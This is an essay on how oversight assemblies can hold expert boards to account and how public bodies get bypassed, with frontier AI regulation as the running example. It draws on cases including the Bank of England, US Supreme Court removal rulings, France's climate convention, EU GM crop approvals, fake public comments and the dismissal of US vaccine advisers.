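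Interest rates meet most of these conditions, although they affect savers and borrowers differently. Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about promises, because a government that announced strict limits would be tempted to relax them when a domestic company fell behind. It meets most of the others poorly. There is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, public opinion on AI is still forming, many safeguards are unproven, and developers employ many of the people best qualified to check a board's work. An AI board should therefore get a narrower mandate and closer supervision than a central bank, at least until testing methods settle.

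The Bank's target also works because a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, publishes the inflation figure. An AI board that designed and ran the tests of a safety filter and reported the filter's miss rate could meet the target by choosing easy requests, so another organisation should do at least some of the measuring.

Even this mandate leaves the committee a lot of discretion. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, told the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, that inflation would return to 2% "in the medium term". How soon depends on factors such as the nature of the shock, the structure of the economy and people's expectations, all of which the committee judges itself.

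### The duty to reply

If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the governor and the Chancellor must exchange open letters. Governments have included this rule in the committee's instructions since 1997, according to HM Treasury, the finance ministry. Because a published number triggers the letters, neither side can skip an explanation it finds inconvenient.

Inflation of 3.3% in March 2026 triggered one exchange. Bailey explained that the unexpected part of the rise came mainly from motor fuel, after war in the Middle East had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. He said Bank staff now expected inflation of 3.3% in the third quarter, 1.4 points above their February forecast, and that the committee had kept its interest rate at 3.75%. He copied the letter to the chair of the Treasury Committee, whose MPs can question him in public. The letter covers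 Bovens's first stage well.

The debate stage is weaker. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), carries the same date as Bailey's letter and begins by thanking him and acknowledging his projections. Bailey had also written in September and December 2025, and his three letters open in almost identical words. In September 2022, when inflation had reached 10.1%, about five times the target, the Chancellor at the time also replied to the Governor's letter on the same day. Any real argument presumably happens in private or before the Treasury Committee.

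Bailey also kept his job after missing the target by that much. Dismissing him might have punished bad luck, since much of the inflation came from an energy shock that no interest rate could have prevented. But the case illustrates how a duty to explain can produce form letters when explanations are required often and have no consequences. Ostbelgien's politicians have a similar duty to the citizens' assembly, and they could just as easily learn to write polite refusals. A duty to reply would be more useful to an oversight assembly if its members could read the first answer, write their own questions and insist on a second answer.

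### Appointment and removal

Whoever appoints a board can choose people who share the assembly's aims. In the delegation model, this reduces the board's bias instead of restraining it. Removal is the harshest consequence for a board that departs from those aims. Both powers can also turn experts into loyalists, so legislators often allow removal only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court sharply limited legislators' ability to restrict removal in this way in one ruling, but in another it upheld such protection for the Federal Reserve.

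The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed presidents to remove its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Court had upheld that protection in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

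The Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, all of which counts as executive power. Roberts also argued that voters know whom to blame when one elected person is in charge.

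The Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Trump v. Cook*, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. The Court let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority held that a valid cause must imply unfitness for the job and can't be a pretext for appointing someone more congenial. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. The majority also upheld the protection against removal without cause, reasoning that the Federal Reserve follows a tradition of central banks free from political interference that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States.

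DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) adds that the ruling in Cook's case is provisional, and that Trump could try again to remove her with proper notice. The law firm lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protections are now vulnerable, which is an awkward precedent for people who want a similar regulator for AI.

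An American AI board that licensed models, ordered developers to halt or fined them would almost certainly be exercising executive power, and it would have no two-century tradition to justify an exception. A president could therefore fire its members at will, whatever Congress wrote in the statute. Congress couldn't keep the power to dismiss them for itself either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may remove an official who executes the laws only by impeachment. So neither an elected committee nor a citizens' assembly could have full control of appointments and dismissals on such a board.

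Roberts's point about blame has some force, since a president faces voters and a commissioner doesn't. But voters judge a president on many things at once, and an AI board's members would know that they might lose their jobs for refusing a politically favoured company. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress created to act on nonpartisan expertise, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the newspaper that the opinion could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If lower courts read it that broadly, the staff who test the models would face the same pressure as the board.

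Congress can still require Senate consent to appointments, a quorum for decisions, or a supermajority that includes votes from both parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). These rules restrain a president who wants the board to act, but they are much weaker against one who wants it to do nothing, because he can fire members and leave their seats empty. An empty board would block every model if the law requires its approval before release, and none if the law allows release unless the board objects. Congress would need to choose between these outcomes when writing the law.

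Another option is to separate testing from licensing. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its functions, and cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An independent evaluator could therefore test models and report to Congress, while an ordinary agency under the president decided on licences. The president could ignore the evaluator's findings but couldn't easily suppress them. This arrangement gives up direct control over licensing, so it suits people who fear distorted evidence more than people who fear a reckless president.

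### Budgets and expiry dates

An assembly can also punish a board by cutting its budget, but this hurts the board's testers more than the chair who misled the assembly. If the board missed something because it had too few staff, a cut will make it miss more. Charging developers fees would protect the board from hostile politicians, but the board might come to see the developers as customers. A compulsory levy, fixed by law for several years, is a reasonable compromise. The Bank of England funds its monetary policy work through a levy on banks, which can't switch to another central bank.

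An expiry date ends the board's powers unless legislators renew them, so the board has to justify itself even if nobody has complained. The danger is that deadlock lets the powers lapse. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme that regulated security at high-risk chemical plants. The Senate didn't vote in time after one senator objected, and the government lost its authority to inspect the plants. Any industry that dislikes its regulator can try to get a renewal blocked.

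Legislators may also ignore the expiry date. Congress's authorisation for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, expired in 2013, and the agency kept operating for more than a decade on annual funding. An expiry date would do less damage if a board's power to approve riskier models lapsed while its power to inspect and halt them continued.

Expiry dates work better on the overseers' own emergency powers. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can take over interest-rate decisions by order in extreme economic circumstances. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of parliament approve it, and after three months even with approval. This power is close to Dessein's exception, a veto worth having only when the conflict is extreme. Because the power is explicit and public, ministers also have less excuse for pressuring the committee in private.

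### Published dissents

Disagreement among insiders is one of the few signals an assembly can read without technical training. The Bank of England publishes how each committee member voted. If an AI board approved a model by five votes to four and the four dissenters explained their votes, the assembly would know which questions to ask.

Members may respond by settling their differences before the vote, or by writing for an audience that might offer them their next job. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence that a decision was sound. Dissent also depends on job security. Trump fired the two FTC commissioners from the opposing party, who were the most likely to disagree in public. An assembly could partly protect dissenters by appointing members for single, staggered terms, so that nobody has to please anyone to be reappointed.

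### Counter-expertise

All these tools work better if the assembly can get technical advice that the board doesn't control. Germany built this into its search for a place to bury high-level nuclear waste. A state-owned company looks for the site, a federal office supervises the company, and the National Civil Society Body watches both.

Under the 2017 site selection law, the body has 18 members. The two chambers of parliament elect twelve public figures. The environment minister appoints six citizens, two of them from the younger generation, after a selection process that starts with randomly chosen residents. Members may not sit in a parliament or government or have a commercial interest in the search. They can inspect the files of the company, the federal office and the geological services, question the institutions at any time, commission scientific studies and send recommendations to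 parliament. When they publish a recommendation, they must record dissenting votes.

The right to inspect files is the most valuable of these powers, because members don't have to know in advance which question to ask. An equivalent right for AI would cover test results and correspondence with developers. Some of that material is too dangerous to circulate, so access is much harder to arrange than it is for geological surveys.

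But the German body can't block or change a decision. The law aimed for a site by 2031. In 2022 the company announced that the choice might take until some time between 2046 and 2068. The body could examine and criticise that estimate, but then had to leave the matter to the ministry and parliament. It provides Bovens's first two stages and relies on politicians for the third, so politicians have to stay interested for several decades.

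The American case is less encouraging. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so it wouldn't have to rely on the executive branch and lobbyists for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Over 23 years it produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to genetic engineering. In the 1980s, some of these reports cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which angered his supporters.

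Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. They stopped funding the office, which cost roughly $22 million a year, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Its critics argued that its reports often came too late to affect legislation and that Congress could get advice from universities and the National Academies. The complaint about timing was fair, and late reports would be a more serious problem for AI. But universities were a poor substitute, because they choose their own subjects and nobody there had the job of answering a committee's questions.

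Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but it stopped funding it. Of the independent bodies, *Slaughter* leaves advisers to Congress safest from a president, but the office's closure shows that they also need protection from the legislators they serve, who may find their advice unwelcome or see them as an easy saving. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up its own technology assessment team, which has the advantage of belonging to an institution that Congress uses for much else. For an AI assembly, the law could reserve a fixed share of the expert board's levy for counter-expertise, so that closing the service would require a new law and a recorded vote.

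## How do public bodies get bypassed?

Reply duties, budgets and counter-expertise help an assembly only if the decision reaches it. A bypass happens when somebody makes the real decision where the assembly can't affect it. It differs from capture, in which outside interests or politicians gain control of the body itself.

Public bodies are commonly bypassed in six ways. Organisers can frame the question so narrowly that they have already made the main choice. A government can adopt the recommendations it likes and weaken the rest. A default rule can settle the matter when a public body fails to agree. Officials can relabel a policy choice as a technical one, or move the decision to a company, another country or an emergency power. Finally, funders can withdraw a public body's money.

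### Narrow framing

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's Citizens' Convention on Climate in April 2019, after a planned rise in the carbon tax helped set off months of "Yellow Vest" protests. The government asked 150 residents, chosen by lot, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, at a cost of €6.7 million. The fullest account is *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), by a group of 30 researchers who observed the sessions.

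A governance committee set the agenda and divided members into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption, all of which concern how people use energy. The convention therefore said little about how France should produce energy, including the role of nuclear power.

The voting rules narrowed the choice further. Members voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks of up to 13, so someone who objected to a single measure might have to reject 12 others to stop it. Members learned the rules only a few hours before voting began. All but one block passed, almost all with at least 85% support. Giraudet and colleagues think block voting helped produce these high figures.

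Members, as well as organisers, narrowed the agenda. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey favoured raising the carbon tax. When economists came to discuss it in the second session, a few members angrily interrupted them, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. The convention never returned to the subject.

In most citizens' assemblies, the politician or institution that asks the question also decides how to respond to the answer, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A government could ask an assembly on AI which safeguards a developer should add before releasing a model. Members might answer well without getting to say that the developer shouldn't release the model.

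To prevent this, members need the right to add questions, reword them and vote on each measure separately. At two minutes each, 149 separate votes would take about five hours of a three-day session. Members with an open agenda may also spend effort on proposals that fail. The French convention went beyond its instructions to propose constitutional changes and a new crime of ecocide, or severe destruction of nature, and these proposals met some of the stiffest resistance.

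### Selective adoption

Macron had promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government. In return, he asked for measures that were ready to become law, and a team of lawyers helped members draft them. The members submitted 149 proposals. A week after the last working session, Macron accepted 146 and rejected three. He said that a new preamble to the constitution might place nature above all liberties, that a 4% tax on dividends would hurt competitiveness, and that a lower motorway speed limit would repeat one of the mistakes that provoked the Yellow Vests.

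The government then turned many of the other proposals into a bill, but weakened a lot of them. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours, and the bill reduced this to two and a half hours. According to *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, by Foulon and Delage, published by the consultancy Carbone 4, this affected only five routes, all unprofitable for Air France. Members wanted shops to sell half of their products in bulk by 2030, but the bill required only large shops to sell in bulk, on 20% of their floor space. The bill also made ecocide a lesser offence instead of a crime. A ministry source told the news site Natura Sciences that the government had openly disagreed with the convention on some measures, including ecocide.

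Sources disagree on the share of proposals that survived. The government counted 75 as implemented and 71 as in progress, according to *Citizen's panel slams French government response to reducing emissions* (2021). Together these make up all 146 that Macron had accepted. The activists Bourdeaud and Ollivier, in *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies*, count only 15 as effectively implemented. Three other counts separate diluted proposals from rejected ones: one in *What went wrong with the French climate convention*, one by Foulon and Delage, and one by Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

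| Count | Adopted unchanged | Changed or partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention*, on the bill sent to parliament and executive measures | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Foulon and Delage, on the bill as of May 2021 | 18 proposals (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, published in 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Only 10–20% got through unchanged on any of these counts. The first two differ widely on rejections, although they cover versions of the bill only a few months apart. The line between dilution and rejection was probably drawn in different places. For example, a ban on five unprofitable air routes could count as either.

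Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the convention had more influence than people generally assume. Some of its proposals were new to the political debate, and the government responded better to detailed recommendations than to vague ones. It also preferred incentives to regulation. Their study was published by a network devoted to climate assemblies, but its count includes several years of implementation that earlier counts couldn't. In Missions Publiques' *Citizens' assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, Smith said that members were disappointed partly because ambitious laws take years.

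In February 2021, the members reconvened to mark the government's work out of ten. On average they gave it 3.3 for following up their proposals and 2.5 for putting France on course to meet the climate target fairly. They gave 7.6 when asked how much citizens' assemblies can improve democracy. About 20 of the 96 valid ballots on the first question were zeros, and a similar number of members gave zero to many individual measures regardless of what the government had done. Giraudet and colleagues suspect a protest vote. Without the zeros, the average on the first question would still have been only about 4.2.

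The low score on the climate target is harder to interpret. The government's own study estimated that the government's measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. But nobody had calculated whether the convention's full package would have met it. Members received only a rough rating of each measure's effect, a few days before their final vote.

The obvious safeguard is a duty to reply to every recommendation, with someone outside the government deciding whether each counts as adopted, changed or refused. France already has a reply duty towards experts. According to its independent climate council, the Haut conseil pour le climat (2026), the government must answer the council's recommendations within six months. By contrast, when the member of parliament Forteza (2021) asked the environment minister in May 2021 about the promise to take up the citizens' climate convention's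 proposals "without filter", in *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, she had to renew the question the following January. It lapsed in June 2022 when the parliamentary term ended. The campaign network Réseau Action Climat compiled its own table, *Tableau comparatif* (2021), of what the government and each chamber of parliament had done to the proposals.

Answering 149 proposals properly would take officials months. A government that knows it will have to do this may ask safer questions or not convene an assembly at all. The organisers of the next two French conventions ruled out writing laws. An assembly on AI could reduce the burden by making a few precise recommendations, which are also harder to weaken without anyone noticing. For example, "at most one failure in 10,000" is harder to reinterpret than "strong safeguards".

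### The right to refuse

A government may be doing its job when it rejects an assembly's advice. Voters can remove a president for a bad decision, but they can't remove the convention's 150 members once their work is finished. Governments also have to fit each policy into a budget, and the convention's technical advisers estimated that its measures would cost around €6 billion a year. Macron's promise also could not bind parliament, whose members proposed over 7,000 amendments to the bill.

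The convention could have sought a mandate from voters. The prime minister had invited members to recommend which measures should go to a referendum, although Macron would have made the final decision. Members voted by large majorities against sending their technical measures to one. Some feared having to campaign, and others argued that the public wouldn't be as enlightened as they had become. Their reluctance is close to what Lafont criticizes when she says that assemblies bypass everyone who doesn't take part.

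The measures proposed for a referendum might well have won. More than 65% of respondents in the researchers' survey supported each one. But 74% of those who had heard of the convention doubted that its members were representative, so a campaign could have gone badly. Irish voters backed same-sex marriage and the legalisation of abortion in referendums that followed citizens' assemblies, but they rejected some other proposals from such bodies.

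The case for a right to refuse justifies Macron's three vetoes better than what happened to the other 146 proposals. He announced the vetoes within days and gave reasons that voters could judge. If a government counts a greatly weakened measure as "implemented", voters may not realise it has refused anything. Terra Nova's *Citizens Climate Convention* (2020), written while the bill was still being drafted, warned against future conventions becoming mere communication tools for decisions that take no account of them.

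### Default rules

Elected bodies get bypassed when the EU authorises genetically modified (GM) crops. The steps below led to the renewed approval of a maize that tolerates two weedkillers. Most of the dates come from the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026).

1. A company applies. In April 2024, Bayer asked to renew permission to sell products made from the maize in the EU. The permission doesn't cover growing it there.
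2. The European Food Safety Authority, an expert board, assesses the risks. In November 2025, it published a favourable opinion, having found no new hazards.
3. The European Commission, the EU's executive, puts a draft decision to a committee of officials from the member states. Accepting or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On 27 April 2026, there was no such majority either way.
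4. The Commission takes the decision to an appeal committee, which votes under the same rule. On 2 June, this committee was deadlocked too.
5. The Commission decides alone. It renewed the authorisation on 29 June.

The European Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but it can't veto the decision. It objected to this one on 8 July, after 98 similar resolutions since 2014. Objecting earlier doesn't seem to help much. In February 2026, Parliament opposed the renewal of another maize, T25, and the Commission approved the renewal a month later. The European Commission (2026) replied that the law required a decision on the application and that, after two votes without a qualified majority, it had to decide itself. It gave almost the same reply about another product after the same sequence.

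Abstentions make deadlock more likely because they help neither side reach 65%. In theory, the Commission could approve a crop even if countries with 60% of the EU's population voted against it and the rest abstained. The food agency's opinion then effectively decides the matter, although the agency was only supposed to advise.

The Commission has a reasonable defence. Elected legislators wrote the rules, an applicant is entitled to an answer, and Agence Europe's *Commission authorises new maize and renews authorisation for two GM oilseed rape* confirms that the Commission is legally obliged to decide when there is a deadlock. National ministers also know that the Commission will decide if they abstain, so they may be happy to let it take the blame.

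Parliament wants the Commission to stop authorising GM crops without a qualified majority of member states. This would close the bypass, but as few as four countries with over 35% of the EU's population could then block a safe crop, and abstaining would have the same effect as voting against. A milder remedy would be to count only votes for and against and publish how each country voted, though a handful of states might then decide for everyone when most abstain.

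An oversight assembly that failed to agree on an AI model would have the same problem. If the law put the expert board's recommendation into effect after a deadlock, a developer that favored the recommendation could get its way by keeping the assembly divided.

### Relabelling

Parliament also complains that the food agency's opinions on the maize left out several wider environmental, social and economic effects, which the agency considers outside its remit. The agency's panel on GM crops doesn't assess weedkiller residues on the plants either. It makes sense to limit the remit of food-safety scientists, because they have no special authority over how Europeans should farm. But when governments are deadlocked, a finding that the maize is safe to eat also settles whether the EU should buy crops designed for heavy weedkiller use.

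A change of definition can take a class of products out of public control. The French campaign group Inf'OGM describes an EU proposal, due before Parliament in 2026, on plants made with newer gene-editing techniques. Plants in the first of its two categories would no longer need authorisation or a risk assessment, and only their seeds would need a label. Supporters of such rules argue that breeders could have produced many of the same plants by conventional means. That is a scientific argument for skipping the risk assessment, but it doesn't settle whether shoppers should be able to tell how a plant was bred.

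Something similar could happen if an expert board had sole control over which AI models count as frontier AI. Raising the computing power threshold for oversight might look like routine maintenance while exempting half the industry. The assembly could insist on approving any definition change that removes products from oversight, but this would slow necessary updates and let a board's opponents block them to win concessions. A compromise is to let a board's change take effect at once but lapse after six months unless the assembly approves it.

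### Change of venue

The French government let companies help decide on restrictions that a citizens' convention had publicly proposed for them. The convention wanted to ban advertising for the products that cause the most emissions. The government's bill banned it only for fossil fuels and left the broadcasting regulator and the industry to draw up codes of conduct for other products. An assessment by the convention's own support group found no further details of the codes' content, any constraints or the deadlines (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2021). On advertising for food high in fat, sugar or salt, the government said it preferred voluntary commitments from the industry.

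A government can also say that the decision belongs to another jurisdiction. When the convention asked for better fishing quotas, the French government pointed to the EU's common fisheries policy. Foulon and Delage object that ministers from the member states set those quotas, so France had a vote on them.

The farming of the GM maize moves abroad. European farmers can't grow it, but companies can import it. One of the weedkillers it tolerates, glufosinate, lost its EU approval in 2018, so farmers elsewhere can spray the crop with a chemical that European farmers can't use. A country that banned its own developers from training dangerous AI models but let residents use foreign ones would have the same gap, and would still face much of the risk despite losing the industry.

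The remedy is to apply the same conditions to every product sold in the country, wherever it was made. This invites trade disputes, and residents might lose access to useful foreign models or find ways around the block. Voluntary codes are easier to deal with. The law can set a date on which the assembly's rule takes effect unless the industry's code has met published criteria. The drawback is that companies carry on as before until that date.

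Emergency powers are the fastest way to take a decision away from the body that normally makes it. A government could declare that national security required it to deploy an AI model that the expert board had not approved, and keep its reasons secret. Britain's power to take over interest-rate decisions is a useful precedent because it is time-limited. But a short limit could interrupt a response that was still needed, and an AI model can't always be recalled once released.

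### Withdrawal of support

The Danish Board of Technology advised Denmark's parliament for about 25 years and was known abroad for involving the public in debates about new technology. Parliament set it up in 1986 for a limited time and gave it a new legal basis in 1995, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies.

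In 2011, Danish politicians proposed closing the Danish Board of Technology in the 2012 national budget. The German Bundestag's *Statement for the parliamentary hearing*, supported by members of all its party groups, expressed the "deepest surprise". Armin Grunwald, the president of the European network, joined the directors of sister organisations in asking Denmark's parliament to reconsider. They were defending colleagues, but they were also the people best placed to compare the board with similar bodies. Parliament abolished the board anyway, and a non-profit foundation replaced it in June 2012.

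The foundation expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) a year. It planned to hold meetings to choose subjects and find funders for them, and to take on projects for outside clients. EPTA stressed that this funding must not compromise the foundation's independence. But even if every study is impartial, a body that depends on commissions will struggle to investigate a problem that no client wants investigated. The loss in Denmark is easier to miss than the closure of America's Office of Technology Assessment, because the Danish body's name and expertise survived.

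Denmark held a public hearing before closing the board, so requiring one would not have saved it. Fixing its funding for longer than a parliamentary term would have protected it better, because the politicians who wanted to close it would have had to win another election first. The drawback is that a newly elected government would have to keep funding a body that might be useless.

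## When has public or political input damaged technical regulation?

Closing the bypasses helps only if the input that reaches the decision is worth having. Companies' contractors have forged public comments, and a small, highly motivated minority has been mistaken for the whole public. A minister has replaced an entire expert board. Critics argue that legislators who follow public fears spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones.

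### Comments from people who never wrote them

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked the public about repealing net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster service. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

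About 8.5 million of the fake net neutrality comments sent to the FCC came from a campaign for repeal. According to Common Dreams (2021), a non-profit whose members include AT&T and Comcast ran the campaign for $4.2 million, or roughly 50 cents per fake comment. It used marketing firms that were supposed to attract real supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all of them made up the responses. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million fake comments opposing repeal to a single college student in California.

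The attorney general's office wrote that the industry's comments gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal. But the comments probably didn't change the result, because the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal. Ryan Singel of Stanford University analysed about 800,000 comments that weren't form letters or duplicates and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. The FCC still went ahead. The fraud did more damage to the consultation, since it buried about four million genuine comments and gave officials a reason to distrust all of them. Three marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits (Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*), about as much as the whole campaign had cost.

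The best-documented recent case is a June 2025 vote by the air quality regulator for 17 million people in Southern California on rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found from public records that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, Canary Media reported. According to an opinion piece carried by ArcaMax, the rules would have prevented 2,500 premature deaths, and the consultant behind the campaign had ties to the gas industry.

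It is less clear how many of these comments were fake. The regulator's staff contacted some of the supposed senders, but only five replied, and three knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of people who hadn't agreed could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people who denied sending anything, but the Sierra Club supported the rules. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. California legislators have asked the state's attorney general to investigate (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). There are similar allegations about comments sent to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator, and a campaigner told Planning Magazine that AI comments make every other comment less credible.

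Regulators can make forged comments pointless by answering each distinct argument once instead of counting comments, so that 20,000 copies of a letter have the same weight as one. Language models weaken this defence because they can easily write thousands of letters with slightly different arguments, and staff then have to read them all. Identity checks would stop most of this, but they would also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a developer's employee who wants to warn a regulator about an AI model.

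### "GM Nation?"

Real people can give a misleading picture too. In 2002–03 the British government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. The government promised to take the findings into account (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues). The official aim was to learn the public's views "particularly at the grass roots level" (Gaskell, 2004, *Science policy and society*).

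Organisers held hundreds of open meetings around the country and collected about 37,000 feedback forms from people who attended or visited the website. Of these people, 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food, and 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers suspected that the meetings would attract people who already had strong opinions, so they also recruited 77 people for small discussion groups, which met twice, two weeks apart. These participants were less hostile and less certain at the start. The organisers reported that as participants learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to see benefits in medicine and for poor countries.

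A team from Cardiff University, the University of East Anglia and the Institute of Food Research collected data on the debate for 12 months, with behind-the-scenes access. Its survey of the population found that 36% opposed GM food and crops, 13% supported them and 39% were undecided, according to press reports collected by the campaign site GMWatch. The team concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling (FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004)).

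The survey and the feedback forms used different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. If they measured the same attitude, opponents would have been about 11 times as likely as everyone else to send in a form. That is quite plausible, since fewer than one adult in a thousand sent one.

Nick Pidgeon, one of the debate's evaluators, said that their survey broadly matched its findings on widespread concern about risks and the need for independent regulation. The open meetings seem to have given an accurate picture of people's reasons, but not of how many people held them. Levidow (2022) questions whether state-sponsored exercises should be expected to promote democracy at all, and points out that Europeans were already taking part in the argument over GM crops through protests and boycotts. On that view, people who fill a meeting are an organised public and should not be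 treated only as a sampling error. They have a right to be heard, but their views should not be counted as those of the whole population.

The skewed feedback did little harm to the decision. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle and turned down GM beet and oilseed rape, largely because field trials had found that growing them harmed wildlife. The maker of the maize then withdrew it, complaining about the conditions of approval. If the government had simply followed the feedback forms, it would have banned all three. Organisers could correct for this kind of skew cheaply by surveying a random sample at the same time and publishing the two sets of results side by side.

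### The dismissal of America's vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is an expert board that has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. Its members review the evidence and vote in public, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt their recommendations. The committee's advice has much more force than most because American law requires most private insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends.

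On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, by tdefender, the newsletter of an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern on any expert board, but Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in the medical journal JAMA that the share of ACIP members reporting one had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Dismissing only those members would have removed about one person.

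Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. He also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that prepare evidence for the committee, calling their organisations special interests. The recommendations then changed quickly:

| Change | Who made it | After the court order of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID vaccine no longer recommended in pregnancy or routine for healthy children (May 2025) | Kennedy's order, without consulting ACIP | Judge did not block Kennedy's order |
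| Flu vaccines to stop containing the preservative thimerosal (June 2025) | New ACIP | Suspended |
| COVID vaccine to be an individual decision (September 2025) | New ACIP | Suspended |
| Hepatitis B vaccine at birth to be an individual decision if the mother tests negative (December 2025) | New ACIP, 8–3 | Suspended |
| Routine childhood vaccines cut from 17 to 11 (January 2026) | The CDC's director, without consulting ACIP | Suspended |

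Kennedy's department went around the committee both before and after he replaced its members, so this was a bypass as well as capture.

Medical societies sued, and Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour on 16 March 2026. Government lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) attached the ruling to their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*. The case concerned the replacements rather than the dismissals, because American law gives advisers little protection from removal but requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced". Murphy compared each new member's record with the committee's charter, which asks for expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Kennedy's department had chosen members in less than four months, a process that had historically taken about two years. Murphy suspended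 13 appointments and all the votes the new committee had taken.

The ruling protected the old recommendations but left the committee with too few members to meet. The government appealed only against the suspension of the appointments. It argues that the appointments bind nobody, because the CDC's director still has to adopt the committee's advice, and that Judge Murphy should have blocked only as many members as necessary to restore balance. Murphy had rejected that option because he would in effect have been choosing the committee himself. Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, told tdefender he didn't understand how a judge could be qualified to assess their expertise. At the appeal hearing in October, Chief Judge David Barron also had doubts, saying it was hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address (Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine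 panel appointments* (2026)).

The committee has not met for a year. In August 2026 regulators approved the first mRNA flu vaccine, for people aged 50 and over. Without a committee recommendation, private insurers don't have to cover it, so some patients have paid for it themselves, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Medical societies are publishing their own advice, which one of their leaders called a "Band-Aid" in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, from a blog critical of the ruling, gives the next meeting date as late February 2027.

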